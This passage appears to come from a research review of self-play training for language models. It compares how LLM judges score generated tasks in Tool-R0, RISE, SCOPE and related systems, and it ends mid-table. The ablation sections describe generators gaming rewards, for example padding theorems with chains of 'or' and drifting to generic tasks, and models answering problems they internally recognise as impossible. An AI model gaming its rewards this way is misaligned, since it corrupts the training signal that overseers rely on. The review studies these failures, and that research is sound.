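Even with the scale known, the curve would be hard to interpret, because the judge changes too. The current Solver scores the tasks, and each round of training alters it. The curve could stay flat because the tasks' coherence and the judge's strictness both held steady, or because the tasks got worse while the judge became more lenient. To tell which happened, someone would have to give tasks from all three rounds to one fixed judge, ideally a stronger model, much as Huang and colleagues did with R-Zero's answers. The same test might also help explain why the smaller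 models stopped improving, or got slightly worse, after about the third round. Acikgoz and colleagues suspect that the Generator and Solver had reached the limits of what their shared base model knows, but a growing share of bad tasks could have produced the same results.

Tasks can also pass a program's checks and still teach the Solver little. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) describes a Generator whose tasks were 99.7% valid, but 99.9% of the valid ones belonged to a single topic. The Solver got 88.6% of the tasks right on all eight attempts, so it had little left to learn from them. Tool-R0 assigns each task a subject in advance, which should prevent the collapse into one topic, but a poor set of tasks can still earn a reward near the maximum.

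### The trip to Paris

Acikgoz and colleagues illustrate the Generator's development with one task from early in training and one from the third round. The early task has one function with two arguments, one call, and a single-sentence request that they describe as "simple and underspecified". The later task, the trip to Paris, has two functions, eleven arguments, and two calls that depend on each other, since the travelers must arrive before they can check in.

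The user wants to travel in the first week of July, but the gold call has the flight leaving on 1 June and arriving on 2 June, with the hotel booked for that night. In the caption, Acikgoz and colleagues write that the solution "correctly decomposes the request into multiple ordered tool calls". The decomposition is correct, but all four dates are in the wrong month.

Changing June to July wouldn't fully repair the task, which is also vague despite its detail. "The first week of July" allows seven departure dates, and the request doesn't specify which. The user also wants a round trip, but the flight function has no argument for a return date.

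The value check should have caught the dates, but failing it lowers the task's score by only 0.2, less than the 0.25 the task would lose if the judge rated it one point lower. The judge should have caught them too, but Acikgoz and colleagues don't give its score for this task. Its instructions allow a 4 for slightly different values that still work and a 1 for a call unrelated to the request, but they don't clearly cover a booking for the wrong month, which falls somewhere between the two.

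The number of functions also looks wrong. Under the published sampling rules, a task with two calls should offer three to five functions, but this one offers only two. The Solver therefore doesn't have to choose between functions and only needs to call each one once. Unless Acikgoz and colleagues shortened the list for print, the Generator didn't follow its instructions here, and none of the published rewards penalizes that.

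The difficulty reward probably did more than the other checks to discourage this task. The Solver's calls count as a match only if they agree exactly with the gold calls, including four dates that contradict the request. Most likely none of the eight attempts would match, so the difficulty reward would be zero.

One example shows that such a task can appear late in training, but not how often. Acikgoz and colleagues write that tasks which pass the checks but train the Solver poorly are infrequent, and become rarer with stronger base models, but they give no count. They also list the lack of automatic measures of ambiguity and answer reliability as a bottleneck for this kind of training. Still, they chose this task to illustrate good late-stage output, which suggests that its faults are easy to overlook.

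### What the later filters can remove

A bad task that earns a high reward doesn't necessarily reach the Solver. The software first reduces each round's 10,000 candidates in steps:

1. It removes near-duplicates by comparing simplified versions of the question, functions and call.
2. It has the Solver attempt each remaining task several times, and discards those where too few attempts agree with the gold call.
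3. It sorts the rest into easy, medium and hard by the Solver's success rate, then picks 2,000 with a balanced mix of difficulties and subjects.

The second step would probably remove the trip to Paris, for the same reason its difficulty reward would be zero. The filter works well when the Generator makes a mistake that the Solver doesn't also make.

The filter works less well for vague tasks. Suppose the Solver responds to the Lisbon request, "anything I should know?", by calling the weather forecast seven times out of eight, only because it tends to favor that call. The gold call is also the forecast, so the task passes as a fairly easy one. The agreement comes from a shared tendency, which is quite likely in two models that started out identical, and the filter can't distinguish it from agreement on a question with one correct answer. The Solver then learns to guess "forecast" when it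 should ask what the user wants.

If the Solver picks the forecast only half of the time, the outcome depends on the cut-off, which Acikgoz and colleagues don't state. The cut-off can't be very strict, because the third step needs some hard tasks to choose from. They also don't report how many candidates each step removes. Together the steps remove four fifths of the candidates, but removing duplicates and balancing the subjects also discards good tasks, so that fraction isn't an error rate.

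These filters make the benchmark results even weaker evidence about the judge. The judge could approve many bad tasks during the Generator's training, and the Solver might still improve because later steps removed many of them. But the Generator wouldn't learn from those removals, because its rewards come earlier.

Some wrong answers do little damage even when the Solver trains on them. The Solver receives partial credit in training, with 0.2 for the function's name, 0.3 for using the right arguments and 0.5 for their values. If it answered the Paris task with July dates and got everything else right, it would still score about 0.82 out of 1 for accuracy. If all four attempts in a group used July dates, they would all lose the same amount, so the wrong month would not affect how they compare with each other. A task like this can still teach the Solver which functions to call and which arguments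 to fill in.

The Solver's remaining mistakes are consistent with this. Acikgoz and colleagues found that self-play cut structural errors, such as calling the wrong function or making the wrong number of calls, by nearly half. Errors of meaning, mainly wrong or missing values, also became less common but were the largest remaining problem. Unreliable values in the gold calls might partly explain this, although small models get values wrong for many other reasons.

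### Outside tests and criticism

No independent group appears to have published a replication of Tool-R0 or an audit of its tasks. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026), citing Tool-R0 among other systems, argue in *RODS* that generating tasks without any starting data often fails to keep them coherent over several turns of conversation. By coherence they mean that all the turns serve one goal, which is a broader requirement than a request matching its call. Tool-R0 rarely attempts this, since only a tenth of its tasks contain a conversation, and those are limited to one gold call.

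Fang and colleagues start from 400 tasks written by people. Their software plans new tool calls and runs them in a simulated environment, and a language model then writes user requests to fit those calls. This order should make a mismatch like the one between July and June less likely. On a benchmark of multi-turn tool use, a 4-billion-parameter model reached 56.0% with this method and 50.0% when trained on the original 400 tasks alone. Their main comparisons are with training on fixed data and with a method that adds feedback to the environment, so they haven't tested their criticism of Tool-R0 against Tool-R0 itself.

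## How other self-play systems judge their own questions

Acikgoz and colleagues never trained Tool-R0 without its coherence reward, but researchers have run similar experiments on five other self-play systems. In each system, a language model scores or screens the Generator's tasks, and the researchers retrained the system after removing this judge or part of its role. The systems cover general questions, chat instructions, formal mathematics, questions about pictures, and research and writing tasks. The judges receive different inputs, their scores control different parts of training, and only some of the judges change during training.

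### Who judges, and what the judge reads

RISE is the closest to Tool-R0, because the current Solver does the judging. Its Generator looks at an unlabelled picture, names a skill such as counting, and writes a question. The Solver then gets the picture, the skill and the question, and decides whether the question is valid. *RISE* argues that this needs no extra model and that a model that answers questions should also be able to assess whether they are acceptable. The Generator doesn't judge its own questions, which is meant to make reward hacking harder. But, as in Tool-R0, the Generator and Solver start from the same base model and may share its blind spots.

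In Multi-Agent Evolve, Chen and colleagues use one 3-billion-parameter model as Generator, Solver and judge, so every update for one role also changes the other two. To judge a question, the model reads only the question, writes an analysis and then gives a score from 1 to 10. It also scores the Solver's answers, because the system has no answer key. If the judge misreads a question, it may both approve the question and reward wrong answers to it.

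The other three systems use a frozen copy of the starting model, which stays the same while the Generator and Solver learn.

*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) first describes LSP-Zero, a purely adversarial game. A separate reward model, trained to predict which responses people prefer, scores the Solver's responses to the Generator's instructions. Training rewards the Solver for high scores and the Generator for low ones. The full version, LSP, adds a single quality score from the frozen copy for each instruction and response, read together.

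Self-Guided Self-Play works on theorems in Lean, a formal language that lets a program check proofs. The Generator receives one unsolved problem from a fixed set of 3,323 and writes a simpler theorem meant to help solve it. The judge, which Bailey and colleagues call the Guide, reads the new theorem alongside the unsolved problem.

*SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) uses the frozen copy to judge both tasks and answers. The Generator takes a Wikipedia article and writes an open-ended task about it, such as a summary or a plan. The judge reads the task along with the source material and passes or rejects the task. If the task passes, the judge uses the article to write a list of requirements for a good answer and grades the Solver's answers against that list. The Solver never receives the article and has to search for the information.

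SCOPE's judge can compare a task with an article, and the Guide can compare a theorem with the problem it should help to solve. Multi-Agent Evolve's judge has only the question's wording to judge by, so it is probably the most likely of the three to approve a flawed question that reads well.

### What the judges look for

Multi-Agent Evolve's prompt reserves scores of 1 to 3 for questions that are unsolvable, contradictory, contrary to common sense or too open-ended, and 4 to 7 for ambiguous ones. The prompt is inconsistent about missing details, because a question with "insufficient information" belongs in the lowest band but one with "missing constraints" belongs in the middle band. The vague Lisbon request, "anything I should know?", fits both descriptions, so the judge could reasonably give it any score from 1 to 7.

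Chen and colleagues publish one question with a low score and one with a high score. The low-scoring question asks for the missing shape in a list of circle, square, triangle, question mark, rectangle and diamond. The list follows no evident rule, so the judge seems to have been right. The high-scoring question asks which of four salt solutions is best for a sore throat, given that it must have a neutral pH and not taste bitter. Two of the options are salt water with baking soda in slightly different strengths, and nothing in the question determines which is better. Baking soda also makes water slightly alkaline, so neither option meets the pH requirement. The question has exact quantities, four neat options and a practical purpose, but no clear answer. This is only one example, but it is the kind of mistake to expect from a judge that doesn't have to solve the question.

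The quality score in Language Self-Play depends mostly on the response rather than the question. The judge awards up to seven points, one for each criterion that the exchange meets. Two criteria assess the instruction, one for whether the task is identifiable and one for whether the instruction is clear, specific and well structured. The other five assess the response, including whether the user will probably like its form and style.

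None of the seven points depends on whether the task is possible. Kuba and colleagues print one instruction, from 1,000 steps into training, that calls for a working submarine that dives to 100 metres using only a 12-litre scuba tank. Another, from step 1,500, calls for a new programming language in under 1,000 characters. Both instructions are clear and specific, so each should earn both points for the instruction. Each time, the Solver first warns that the task may be impossible, then presents a design anyway.

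RISE's judge gives only a yes or a no on whether a question is valid. A valid question must be about the picture, make sense, be answerable from the picture alone, and use the skill that the Generator named. This format avoids having to define what a score of 3 means, but it gives a slightly ambiguous question the same verdict as either a perfect one or a hopeless one.

SCOPE's judge applies two pass-or-fail checks. The task must refer to things the Solver can identify and look up, and it must be grounded in the source document. Neither check requires the task to be specific. For an article about Lisbon, the task "Describe the history of Lisbon" would probably pass both, although it leaves open which facts the answer should contain.

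Kwan and colleagues' theory of why their method keeps working has a similar gap. They argue that the Solver can go on learning only if the grading requirements contain something that it can't work out from the task. They write this condition as

I(G; d | q) = H(G | q) − H(G | q, d) > 0

where *G* is the list of requirements, *d* the document, *q* the task, and *H* a measure of uncertainty. The condition holds if reading the document makes the requirements easier to predict for someone who already knows the task. This is true of a precise task whose answer takes some research. But it is also true of a vague one, and possibly more so, because someone who has read only "Describe the history of Lisbon" has little idea which facts the judge will require. The formula treats information that is hard to find and information that the task forgot to ask for as the same thing.

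### How the scores enter the Generator's reward

The formulas are short enough to put side by side:

```
Multi-Agent Evolve      (quality + difficulty + format) / 3
Language Self-Play      quality - reward model's score
RISE                    difficulty + 0.2 x valid + 0.2 x skill bonus
Self-Guided Self-Play   difficulty x Guide's score
SCOPE                   a x format + b x gate x difficulty
```

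In Multi-Agent Evolve, difficulty is 1 minus the average score that the judge gives to five of the Solver's answers. If *q* is the question's score and *a* is the average score of the answers, both on a scale from 0 to 1, a correctly formatted question earns

(*q* + 1 − *a* + 1) / 3 = (2 + *q* − *a*) / 3

The reward therefore depends only on how much better the judge rates the question than its answers. A clear question earns 0.67 if it and its answers all score 0.9. A self-contradictory question that scores 0.2 earns 0.70 if its answers score 0.1, and they probably would score about that, since nobody can answer it correctly. Unlike Tool-R0, this system doesn't remove the difficulty reward when the Solver always fails. Chen and colleagues recognise that a difficulty reward alone could encourage unsolvable or ambiguous questions and rely on the judge to prevent this. But in their formula,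 the judge's low score for the question roughly cancels what the question gains from being unanswerable.

RISE has a milder version of the same weakness. Its difficulty term is highest, at 0.5, when half of the Solver's ten answers agree, and a yes from the judge adds only 0.2. Leaving the skill bonus aside, an invalid question that splits the answers evenly earns 0.5, while a valid question on which eight of the ten agree earns 0.4. (The skill bonus goes to skills that the Generator has recently neglected. A badly formatted question earns −1.)

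Language Self-Play rewards the Generator most for instructions on which its two scoring models disagree, with the reward model scoring the response low and the frozen copy scoring it high. The frozen copy's influence depends on the scale of the reward model's scores, which Kuba and colleagues don't give.

Self-Guided Self-Play multiplies instead. The Guide rates a theorem's relevance to the unsolved problem from 0 to 5, the complexity of its conclusion from 0 to 4, and whether it has unnecessary premises, as 0 or 1. If complexity is 3 or 4, the Guide's score is 0. Otherwise it is

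relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

which can be at most 8. The difficulty reward is the share of the Solver's eight attempts that failed, but it is 0 if all of them failed or if the theorem was among the easiest 30% in the batch.

The formula penalizes messy theorems more heavily than irrelevant ones. Suppose the Solver proves a theorem in two of eight attempts, so its difficulty is 0.75. If the theorem is clean and directly useful, with a relevance of 4, the Guide gives it a 7 and it earns 5.25. If it is clean but unrelated to the unsolved problem, the Guide still gives it a 4 and it earns 3. A theorem with a tangled conclusion earns nothing at any difficulty.

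SCOPE's difficulty reward has the same shape as R-Zero's and peaks when the Solver's answers meet half of the requirements. If a task fails either of the judge's two checks, it loses its difficulty reward and keeps only the reward for format. A confusing task therefore can't make up for a failed check by being difficult, as it can in RISE and Multi-Agent Evolve, but a vague task that passes both checks still keeps its difficulty reward.

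### What happened without the judge

In three of the systems, the judge also decides which tasks the Solver trains on. Multi-Agent Evolve adds a question to its pool only if the question's quality score is above a minimum. RISE keeps a question only if the judge rates it valid and accepts the majority answer. SCOPE discards tasks that fail its two checks. Removing the judge or its filter hurt performance most in these three systems.

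RISE's comparison shows how the damage develops. These are average scores on seven benchmarks for a 7-billion-parameter model that started at 48.17, in runs without the skill bonus:

| Training steps | With the judge | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50.64 | 50.43 |
| 40 | 51.65 | 50.42 |
| 60 | 51.71 | 44.85 |

For the first 20 steps, the judge made almost no difference. By step 60, the model trained without it was worse than before self-play began. Over the same period, the share of generated questions that were valid and had correct answers fell below 10% without the judge but stayed high with it.

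These runs switched between training the Generator and the Solver every five steps. In runs that switched every 20 steps, the gap at step 60 was only 0.84 points. *RISE* suggests that quick switching helps the Generator exploit its reward faster if nothing controls the quality of its questions, which would explain the difference. But the run without the judge also lost the check on majority answers, so wrong answers may account for part of the drop.

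SCOPE followed a similar course. Kwan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model that initially scored 37.7 on a set of open-ended benchmarks. After three rounds, it scored 43.1 with the judge's checks and 37.4 without them, although the two runs were close until the end of the second round. A separate model, GPT-5.4-mini, scored the benchmarks, so the drop doesn't just reflect the training judge's scoring.

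Without the checks, SCOPE's Generator drifted towards generic tasks that ignored the source document but still earned the Solver middling grades, for which the difficulty reward is highest. Tool-R0's formula would also give a high reward to a vague request that the Solver gets right half of the time. The SCOPE result is the best evidence so far that a Generator will learn to exploit such a reward during training.

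Chen and colleagues tested Multi-Agent Evolve without its filter. They describe no other change, so the judge's score presumably still counted toward the Generator's reward. The average score over 22 benchmarks fell from 59.87 to 56.15, compared with 55.33 for the untrained model. With only the quality reward, the system therefore kept less than a fifth of its improvement. One reason may be that it writes about half of its new questions as variations on questions from the pool, so a bad question that gets in can lead to more bad ones.

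Most of the loss was on eight benchmarks unlike the 967 human-written questions the run started from. Their average fell from 43.96 to 35.55 (recalculated from the eight published scores; the paper gives 33.14). The average on the 14 more familiar benchmarks fell by only about one point.

In another run, Chen and colleagues removed the format rewards but kept the filter, and performance fell by only 0.43 points. They explain that the judge compensates for the missing format check. When the Generator writes a placeholder or a description of the assignment instead of a question, the judge usually gives it a low score and the filter removes it. Even a small model can apparently catch this kind of templated task.

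### When only the reward changes

Bailey and colleagues removed the Guide's score from the Generator's reward and changed nothing else. After about four million outputs, the Generator began to write theorems whose conclusions were long chains of alternatives joined by "or". Eventually more than 80% of its theorems had such conclusions, compared with fewer than 10% of the problems in the fixed set. The conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the usual length.

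To prove "A or B or C", you only need to prove one of them. Adding alternatives can therefore make a theorem longer and more awkward without making it impossible to prove, which is probably why these theorems scored so well on the difficulty reward. The Solver had more usable training problems than in the run with the Guide, but they didn't help it solve the problems in the fixed set.

With the Guide, the Generator's theorems stayed about as short and simple as the original problems. Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to each run and estimated that the Solver would eventually solve 67.1% of the problems with the Guide and 65.5% without it. This difference of 1.6 points is modest, and only slightly above the 1.1 points below which they advise caution. However, the run with the Guide was ahead throughout, which makes a real benefit more likely.

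Showing the Generator an unsolved problem seems to have mattered more than the Guide. Self-play was still well ahead of ordinary reinforcement learning on the fixed set when Bailey and colleagues removed only the Guide, but it was no better when they removed the unsolved problem too.

The Guide also had a good deal of human help. Bailey and colleagues ran a long test, identified flaws in the theorems, and changed the Guide's instructions to penalise them. The rubric explicitly marks down chains of "or", so the experiment shows that a model can enforce a rule against a known fault, which is easier than noticing a new one. A program could also enforce this rule. Bailey and colleagues measured the collapse by tracking the share of conclusions containing "or" and the conclusions' average length. Penalising those two measures might have worked just as well, although the Generator could then have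 produced some other kind of clutter that a program would miss.

Language Self-Play gives weaker evidence. Kuba and colleagues measured how often GPT-4o preferred their trained model's responses to those of the original 3-billion-parameter model. When training started from the original model, the win rate was 40.1% for the purely adversarial version and 40.6% with the quality score, a difference that could easily be chance. They also started from a model they had already trained on Alpaca, an existing set of instructions, which had a win rate of 40.9%. The win rate then fell to 40.0% with purely adversarial training and rose to 43.1% with the quality score.

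The paper reports that self-play without the quality score sometimes degenerated into "adversarial nonsense", but it gives no examples of nonsensical questions. In the only failure it describes, the Solver learned to answer most instructions in Python code, whether or not this was useful. That happened with an earlier reward model. The quality score is also part of the Solver's reward, and five of the score's seven points are about the response, so the improvement may come mostly from better responses rather than better questions.

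### Frozen and adapting judges

*J-Zero* (2026) adapts the judge along with the other roles and argues that a frozen judge eventually can't tell tasks apart. Once the Generator learns to write tasks that always get the top score, the scores cancel out, as equal scores do in Tool-R0. Self-Guided Self-Play rescales the rewards in each batch to run from 0 to 1. If the Guide gave every theorem an 8, the rescaling would cancel out the Guide's score and only difficulty would affect the reward.

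But a frozen judge that no longer pushes the Generator to improve can still keep it from getting worse. If the Generator starts to write chains of "or" again, those theorems get a 0 and training discourages them. This seems to be roughly what happened in Self-Guided Self-Play, where the Guide's average score started high and stayed high through about 200 rounds. Bailey and colleagues think a frozen Guide is enough to prevent the collapse but probably not enough for the hardest problems, because the kind of theorem that helps will change as the Solver improves. They suggest training the Guide on the results, by giving high marks to theorems whose target problem the Solver solved soon afterwards.

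That proposal would provide a way to check whether the judge's judgments are correct, which the adapting judges in RISE and Multi-Agent Evolve lack. RISE's judge changes because it is the Solver, which trains on answering questions. Multi-Agent Evolve rewards its judge only for format. The reward is 1 if the output contains exactly one properly marked score, 0.5 if it contains several, and 0 otherwise, so a judge that gave every question a 9 in the right format would earn the full reward.

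Chen and colleagues found that the average fell from 59.87 to 57.24 when they stopped training the judging role. This drop doesn't show that a judge has to adapt, because the judge in that run still shared its weights with the Generator and the Solver and changed whenever they did. It did lose practice in writing its score in a readable format. That can matter a lot with small models, because Multi-Agent Evolve assigns a neutral score when it can't parse the judge's output. Bailey and colleagues had the same problem with their Guide, which at first produced a readable score only 54.7% of the time. They fixed this before self-play by training it on 2,048 well-formatted examples from GPT-4.1 mini.

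Kwan and colleagues tested whether a more capable judge would help. They varied the judge's size for one of its two jobs, writing requirements or grading answers, kept it at 8 billion parameters for the other, and then trained the Solver for one round. With graders from 4 to 32 billion parameters, the benchmark average stayed between 41.5 and 42.2. Size mattered more for writing the requirements. A 4-billion-parameter model lowered the average by 2.8 points, because it often left out specific facts from the document and wrote requirements that any answer on the right topic could meet. Going from 8 to 32 billion added only half a point.

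So at that stage of training, the frozen judge wasn't limiting the Solver much. But the experiment covered only one round, and Kwan and colleagues didn't vary the model that passes or rejects tasks. A frozen judge could still limit the Solver in a longer run, when the Solver's answers are much better than anything the starting model could write.

### Comparing the ablations

The table puts the main comparisons together. Scores in different rows are on different benchmarks.

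| System | Judge | What it reads | What the test removed | Starting score | With → without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | Current Solver | Picture, skill, question | Reward, filter, answer check | 48.17 | 51.71 → 44.85 |
| SCOPE | Frozen copy | Source material, task | Checks on tasks | 37.7 | 43.1 → 37.4 |
| Multi-Agent Evolve | The one shared model | Question only | Filter | 55.33 | 59.87 → 56.15 |
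| Self-Guided Self-Play | Frozen copy | Theorem, unsolved problem | Reward | – | 67.1 → 65.5 |
| Language Self-Play, original model | Frozen copy | Instruction, response | Reward | 33.3 | 40.6 → 40.1 |
| Language Self-Play, after earlier training | Frozen copy | Instruction, response | Reward | 40.9 | 43.1 → 40.0 |

Systems scored higher with the judge in every comparison, which is decent evidence that judging generated questions helps. Where the judge also controlled the Solver's training data, removing it or its filter lowered scores by 3.7 to 6.9 points and eliminated most or all of the improvement from self-play. Where it affected only the rewards, removing it lowered scores by 0.5 to 3.1 points. The systems differ in too many other ways to conclude from this that control over the training data matters more, but Multi-Agent Evolve also suggests that it does, since it lost most of its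 improvement when only its filter was removed.

Tool-R0 uses its coherence score only as a reward. Going by these results, the score probably helps a little, and it might help more if Tool-R0 also used it to discard some of the 10,000 candidate tasks in each round. That would be a small change, but its benefit would be limited by how well the judge can recognise bad tasks.

The length of training matters too. Without a judge, RISE and SCOPE both did well at first and then fell below their starting scores, and the theorems in Self-Guided Self-Play took millions of outputs to collapse. A short ablation could easily show no difference between training with and without the judge. A test of Tool-R0 without its coherence reward should run for at least the full three rounds, and preferably longer.

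It is still unclear whether the judge has to change during training. Frozen judges worked in three of the systems and changing judges worked in two, but these systems also differ in other ways. Tool-R0 and RISE would both be good places to test this, because the only change needed is to have a frozen copy of the starting Solver do the judging.

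## Whether language models can recognise vague and ill-posed tasks

Discarding candidate tasks with low coherence scores would help Tool-R0 only if its judge gives bad tasks lower scores than good ones. Nobody appears to have published human labels for Tool-R0's tasks, so there is no direct measurement of this. But several groups have had people label other generated tasks as good or bad, then compared a model's judgments with those labels.

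### Tool-calling tasks with human labels

The data most like Tool-R0's comes from Iskander, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Quality Matters*. They examined ToolBench and ToolAlpaca, two training sets whose makers had used ChatGPT to write both the requests and the gold calls. They assessed each request on three criteria:

- **Specificity:** the request contains every detail the model needs to carry it out.
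- **Coherence:** the parts of the request belong together and come in a sensible order.
- **Solvability:** the available functions can do what the user asks.

"Coherence" is narrower here than in Tool-R0, whose judge is mostly supposed to catch poor specificity and calls that don't fit the request. A request for details of NBA players and then a random Chuck Norris joke fails here, although both parts are clear. The vague Lisbon request ("anything I should know?") would pass because it has only one part.

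Five annotators read 674 requests from ToolBench's test set and found that 27.6% lacked specificity, 21.5% lacked coherence and 32.7% were unsolvable. One typical vague request in the training data asks for the forecast at "the party location" without saying where the party is. Iskander and colleagues also considered judging fluency, but dropped it because nearly every request was fluent, including the bad ones.

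They then tested whether GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, could find the unspecific requests among 50 labelled ToolBench tasks. One prompt defined specificity, gave examples and asked for a verdict. Another asked for no verdict. It had the model go through the parameters that the functions need and copy each value from the request, or mark it as missing. A request with any missing value then failed. The published rates work out to 25 bad tasks and 25 good ones, with these results:

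| Prompt | Bad tasks caught | Good tasks wrongly flagged | Bad tasks among those passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a verdict | 9 of 25 | 7 of 25 | 16 of 34 (47%) |
| Extract the values | 21 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 4 of 20 (20%) |

Asking the model for a direct verdict only reduced the share of bad tasks from half to 47%. GPT-3.5 is an old model, but the result may still be relevant to Tool-R0, which also asks its judge for a direct verdict.

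However, extraction would not catch the vague Lisbon request. All three functions on that menu need a city and a date, and the request includes both. It leaves out what the user wants to know, and no parameter corresponds to that.

The sample is small, and people don't fully agree on these criteria either. When the annotators labelled the same 20 tasks, their agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect) was 0.67 for specificity, 0.51 for coherence and 0.41 for solvability. Some of the judge's apparent errors may therefore be borderline cases.

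Filtering ToolBench with these checks did improve training. A 7-billion-parameter model completed 35% of the test tasks when trained on 10,000 random examples, 49% when trained on 10,000 that passed all three checks, and 45% when trained on 73,000 unfiltered ones. On ToolAlpaca, which had fewer errors to begin with, the difference was within the margin of error.

Newer studies of synthetic tool-calling data mostly don't test whether a judge can recognise vague tasks. In *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026), annotators rated 100 tasks from each of three more recent datasets on similar criteria and found consistently high quality. Newer datasets may contain fewer bad tasks, but these ratings don't show how well a judge would find them. *SynAE* (2026) compares a small judge, Mistral-7B, with human labels on 100 tasks and reports a kappa of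 0.61. However, that judge decided whether the generated tool calls and their outputs fulfilled the task, not whether the task itself was specific, so a vague task with a plausible call could easily pass.

### How agreement hides missed tasks

GPT-3.5's judgments of whether ToolAlpaca tasks were solvable agreed with the human labels 92% of the time. But the published rates imply that only six of the 50 tasks were unsolvable, and that GPT-3.5 missed three of them. When most tasks are solvable, a high agreement rate is therefore weak evidence that a model can recognise the unsolvable ones.

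For a filter, the important number is the share of bad tasks among those that pass. Suppose that 20% of the tasks are bad, and that the judge passes 40% of the bad ones and 90% of the good ones. (These numbers are illustrative.) Then

```
bad tasks that pass    0.20 x 0.40 = 0.08
good tasks that pass   0.80 x 0.90 = 0.72
bad share              0.08 / (0.08 + 0.72) = 10%
```

The filter halves the share of bad tasks, but a training set of 2,000 would still contain about 200 of them. The next table varies only the false-positive rate, meaning the share of bad tasks that the judge accepts:

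| False-positive rate | Bad share after filtering | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.7% | 90% |
| 20% | 5.3% | 88% |
| 40% | 10.0% | 84% |
| 60% | 14.3% | 80% |
| 90% | 20.0% | 74% |

A judge that accepted every task would agree with the labels 80% of the time, as often as the judge in the fourth row does, so agreement alone can't distinguish a mediocre filter from no filter.

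A judge that agrees with people less often can still be a good filter if most of its mistakes are rejections of good tasks. In *Synthetic Contrastive Reasoning for Multi-Table Q&A* (2026), GPT-5 decided whether questions matched their database queries. People agreed with it on only 70% of 30 sampled pairs. Seven of the 15 pairs it rejected were good, but only two of the 15 it accepted were bad. Wrongly rejecting good tasks would do little harm to Tool-R0, because it discards four fifths of its candidates anyway.

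Even a strict filter can miss ill-formed tasks. In *DKL* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B rated question-and-answer pairs about books on a scale from 1 to 10, and the filter kept only those with a 10. It removed between a quarter and a third of all pairs, but kept about 29% of the ones that people had called ill-formed.

### Judges as small as Tool-R0's

The judges in Tool-R0 have between 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, and most of the models above are much larger. The best comparison by size is *MathDebugger* (Liang, Qiang and colleagues, 2025), because one of the judges it tests is Qwen2.5-1.5B, the main model in Tool-R0. Its dataset contains 2,000 sound and 2,000 flawed maths questions, all written by language models and checked by people. The flaws are unclear wording, missing information, contradictions, and unrealistic results such as a fractional number of people.

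Liang and colleagues report accuracy and F1, a score that combines precision and recall. With equal numbers of good and bad questions, these two figures are enough to estimate how many of each kind a judge passed. The table covers the easier questions. Its last column applies the pass rates to a hypothetical set in which 20% of the questions are bad.

| Judge | Accuracy | Good passed | Bad passed | Bad share after filtering |
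|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 54% | 58% | 49% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68% | 92% | 56% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72% | 94% | 49% | 12% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60% | 36% | 17% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76% | 86% | 33% | 9% |

The smallest model is barely more accurate than guessing, which would be right 50% of the time. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model is much more accurate, but only because it rejects fewer good questions. It accepts just as many bad ones as the smallest model. The pattern is much the same on the harder questions, where the three Qwen models accept 42%, 49% and 46% of the bad ones. Llama-3.1-8B is far stricter, so leniency doesn't depend on size alone.

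The smallest judge's verdict would also be a weak reward. If each pass earned one point, a good question would average only 0.09 points more than a bad one, far less than the vague Lisbon request gains from its difficulty.

Small models also struggle to identify what is wrong with a flawed question. Liang and colleagues told each model that a question was flawed and asked it to choose among the four kinds of flaw, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. On the easier questions, the 1.5-billion-parameter model was right 36% of the time, the 7-billion-parameter model 55% and the 72-billion-parameter model 78%.

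These results may not apply exactly to Tool-R0. Liang and colleagues had models write flawed questions on purpose, whereas a Generator's mistakes are accidental and might be easier or harder to notice. Tool-R0's judge is also given a gold call, which could reveal a mismatch between the request and the call, or make a vague request look clearer than it is. The judge is a Solver that has had further training, but that doesn't necessarily make it a better judge. The version of Qwen2.5-72B specialised in mathematics detected flawed questions less accurately than the general version, at 68% against 72%.

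Breaking the judgement into steps helped GPT-3.5 with tool requests, so it might seem the obvious remedy for a small judge. Shen, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Verify Math Questions Step by Step*, tested this on 1,299 good and 848 flawed maths questions. Their method checks for leftover instructions such as "please rewrite", then for language errors, impossible conditions, conflicts between conditions, and missing information. These are the bad questions that each model passed, calculated from the published rates:

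| Judge | Direct verdict | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 39% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30% | 16% |

With the extra steps, DeepSeek-R1, a very large reasoning model, passed about half as many bad questions as before and almost exactly as many good ones. The 7-billion-parameter model became more lenient, so a judge of 1.5 billion parameters could well fail to benefit from the steps. Shen and colleagues used verdicts from Qwen2.5-72B to choose which questions to label, which may have distorted the results, especially for Qwen models.

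Requiring several models to agree lowers the false-positive rate further, but it also rejects many good questions. When Shen and colleagues accepted a question only if five models all passed it, 6% of the bad questions and only 51% of the good ones got through.

Small models may still be able to learn to recognise vague and ill-posed tasks. In *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025), Qwen3-1.7B averaged 32.4% on a mixture of solvable and unsolvable problems without training on such problems. A 4-billion-parameter model that had trained on them recognised 87.5% of the unsolvable ones, more than some much larger models did. Tool-R0 does not train its judge in this way.

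There is also evidence that small models detect some flaws without mentioning them. In *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, Du and Hu (2026) gave models impossible problems, such as finding the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined. They recorded each model's internal activity before it began to answer. Even in a model with 1.7 billion parameters, a simple measurement of this activity ranked an impossible maths problem above an answerable one 88% of the time. The models often answered the impossible problems anyway. A developer might be able to use such a measurement as a judge, but Du and Hu tested it mainly on problems that violate formal rules, which vague requests do not.

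### Looking for a flaw and noticing one while solving

Tool-R0's Solver has instructions to assess a task only when it acts as the judge. Models are much better at finding flaws when someone tells them to look.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, measured the difference with 1,200 flawed maths problems. In one, 10% of a library's books are in German, and a later sentence puts the figure at 20%. (Half of the problems have the error in a partly worked solution instead.) Each model saw every problem twice, once as an ordinary problem and once with an instruction to check for errors. These are the shares of problems in which it pointed out the flaw:

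| Model | Ordinary problem | Told to check |
|---|---|---|
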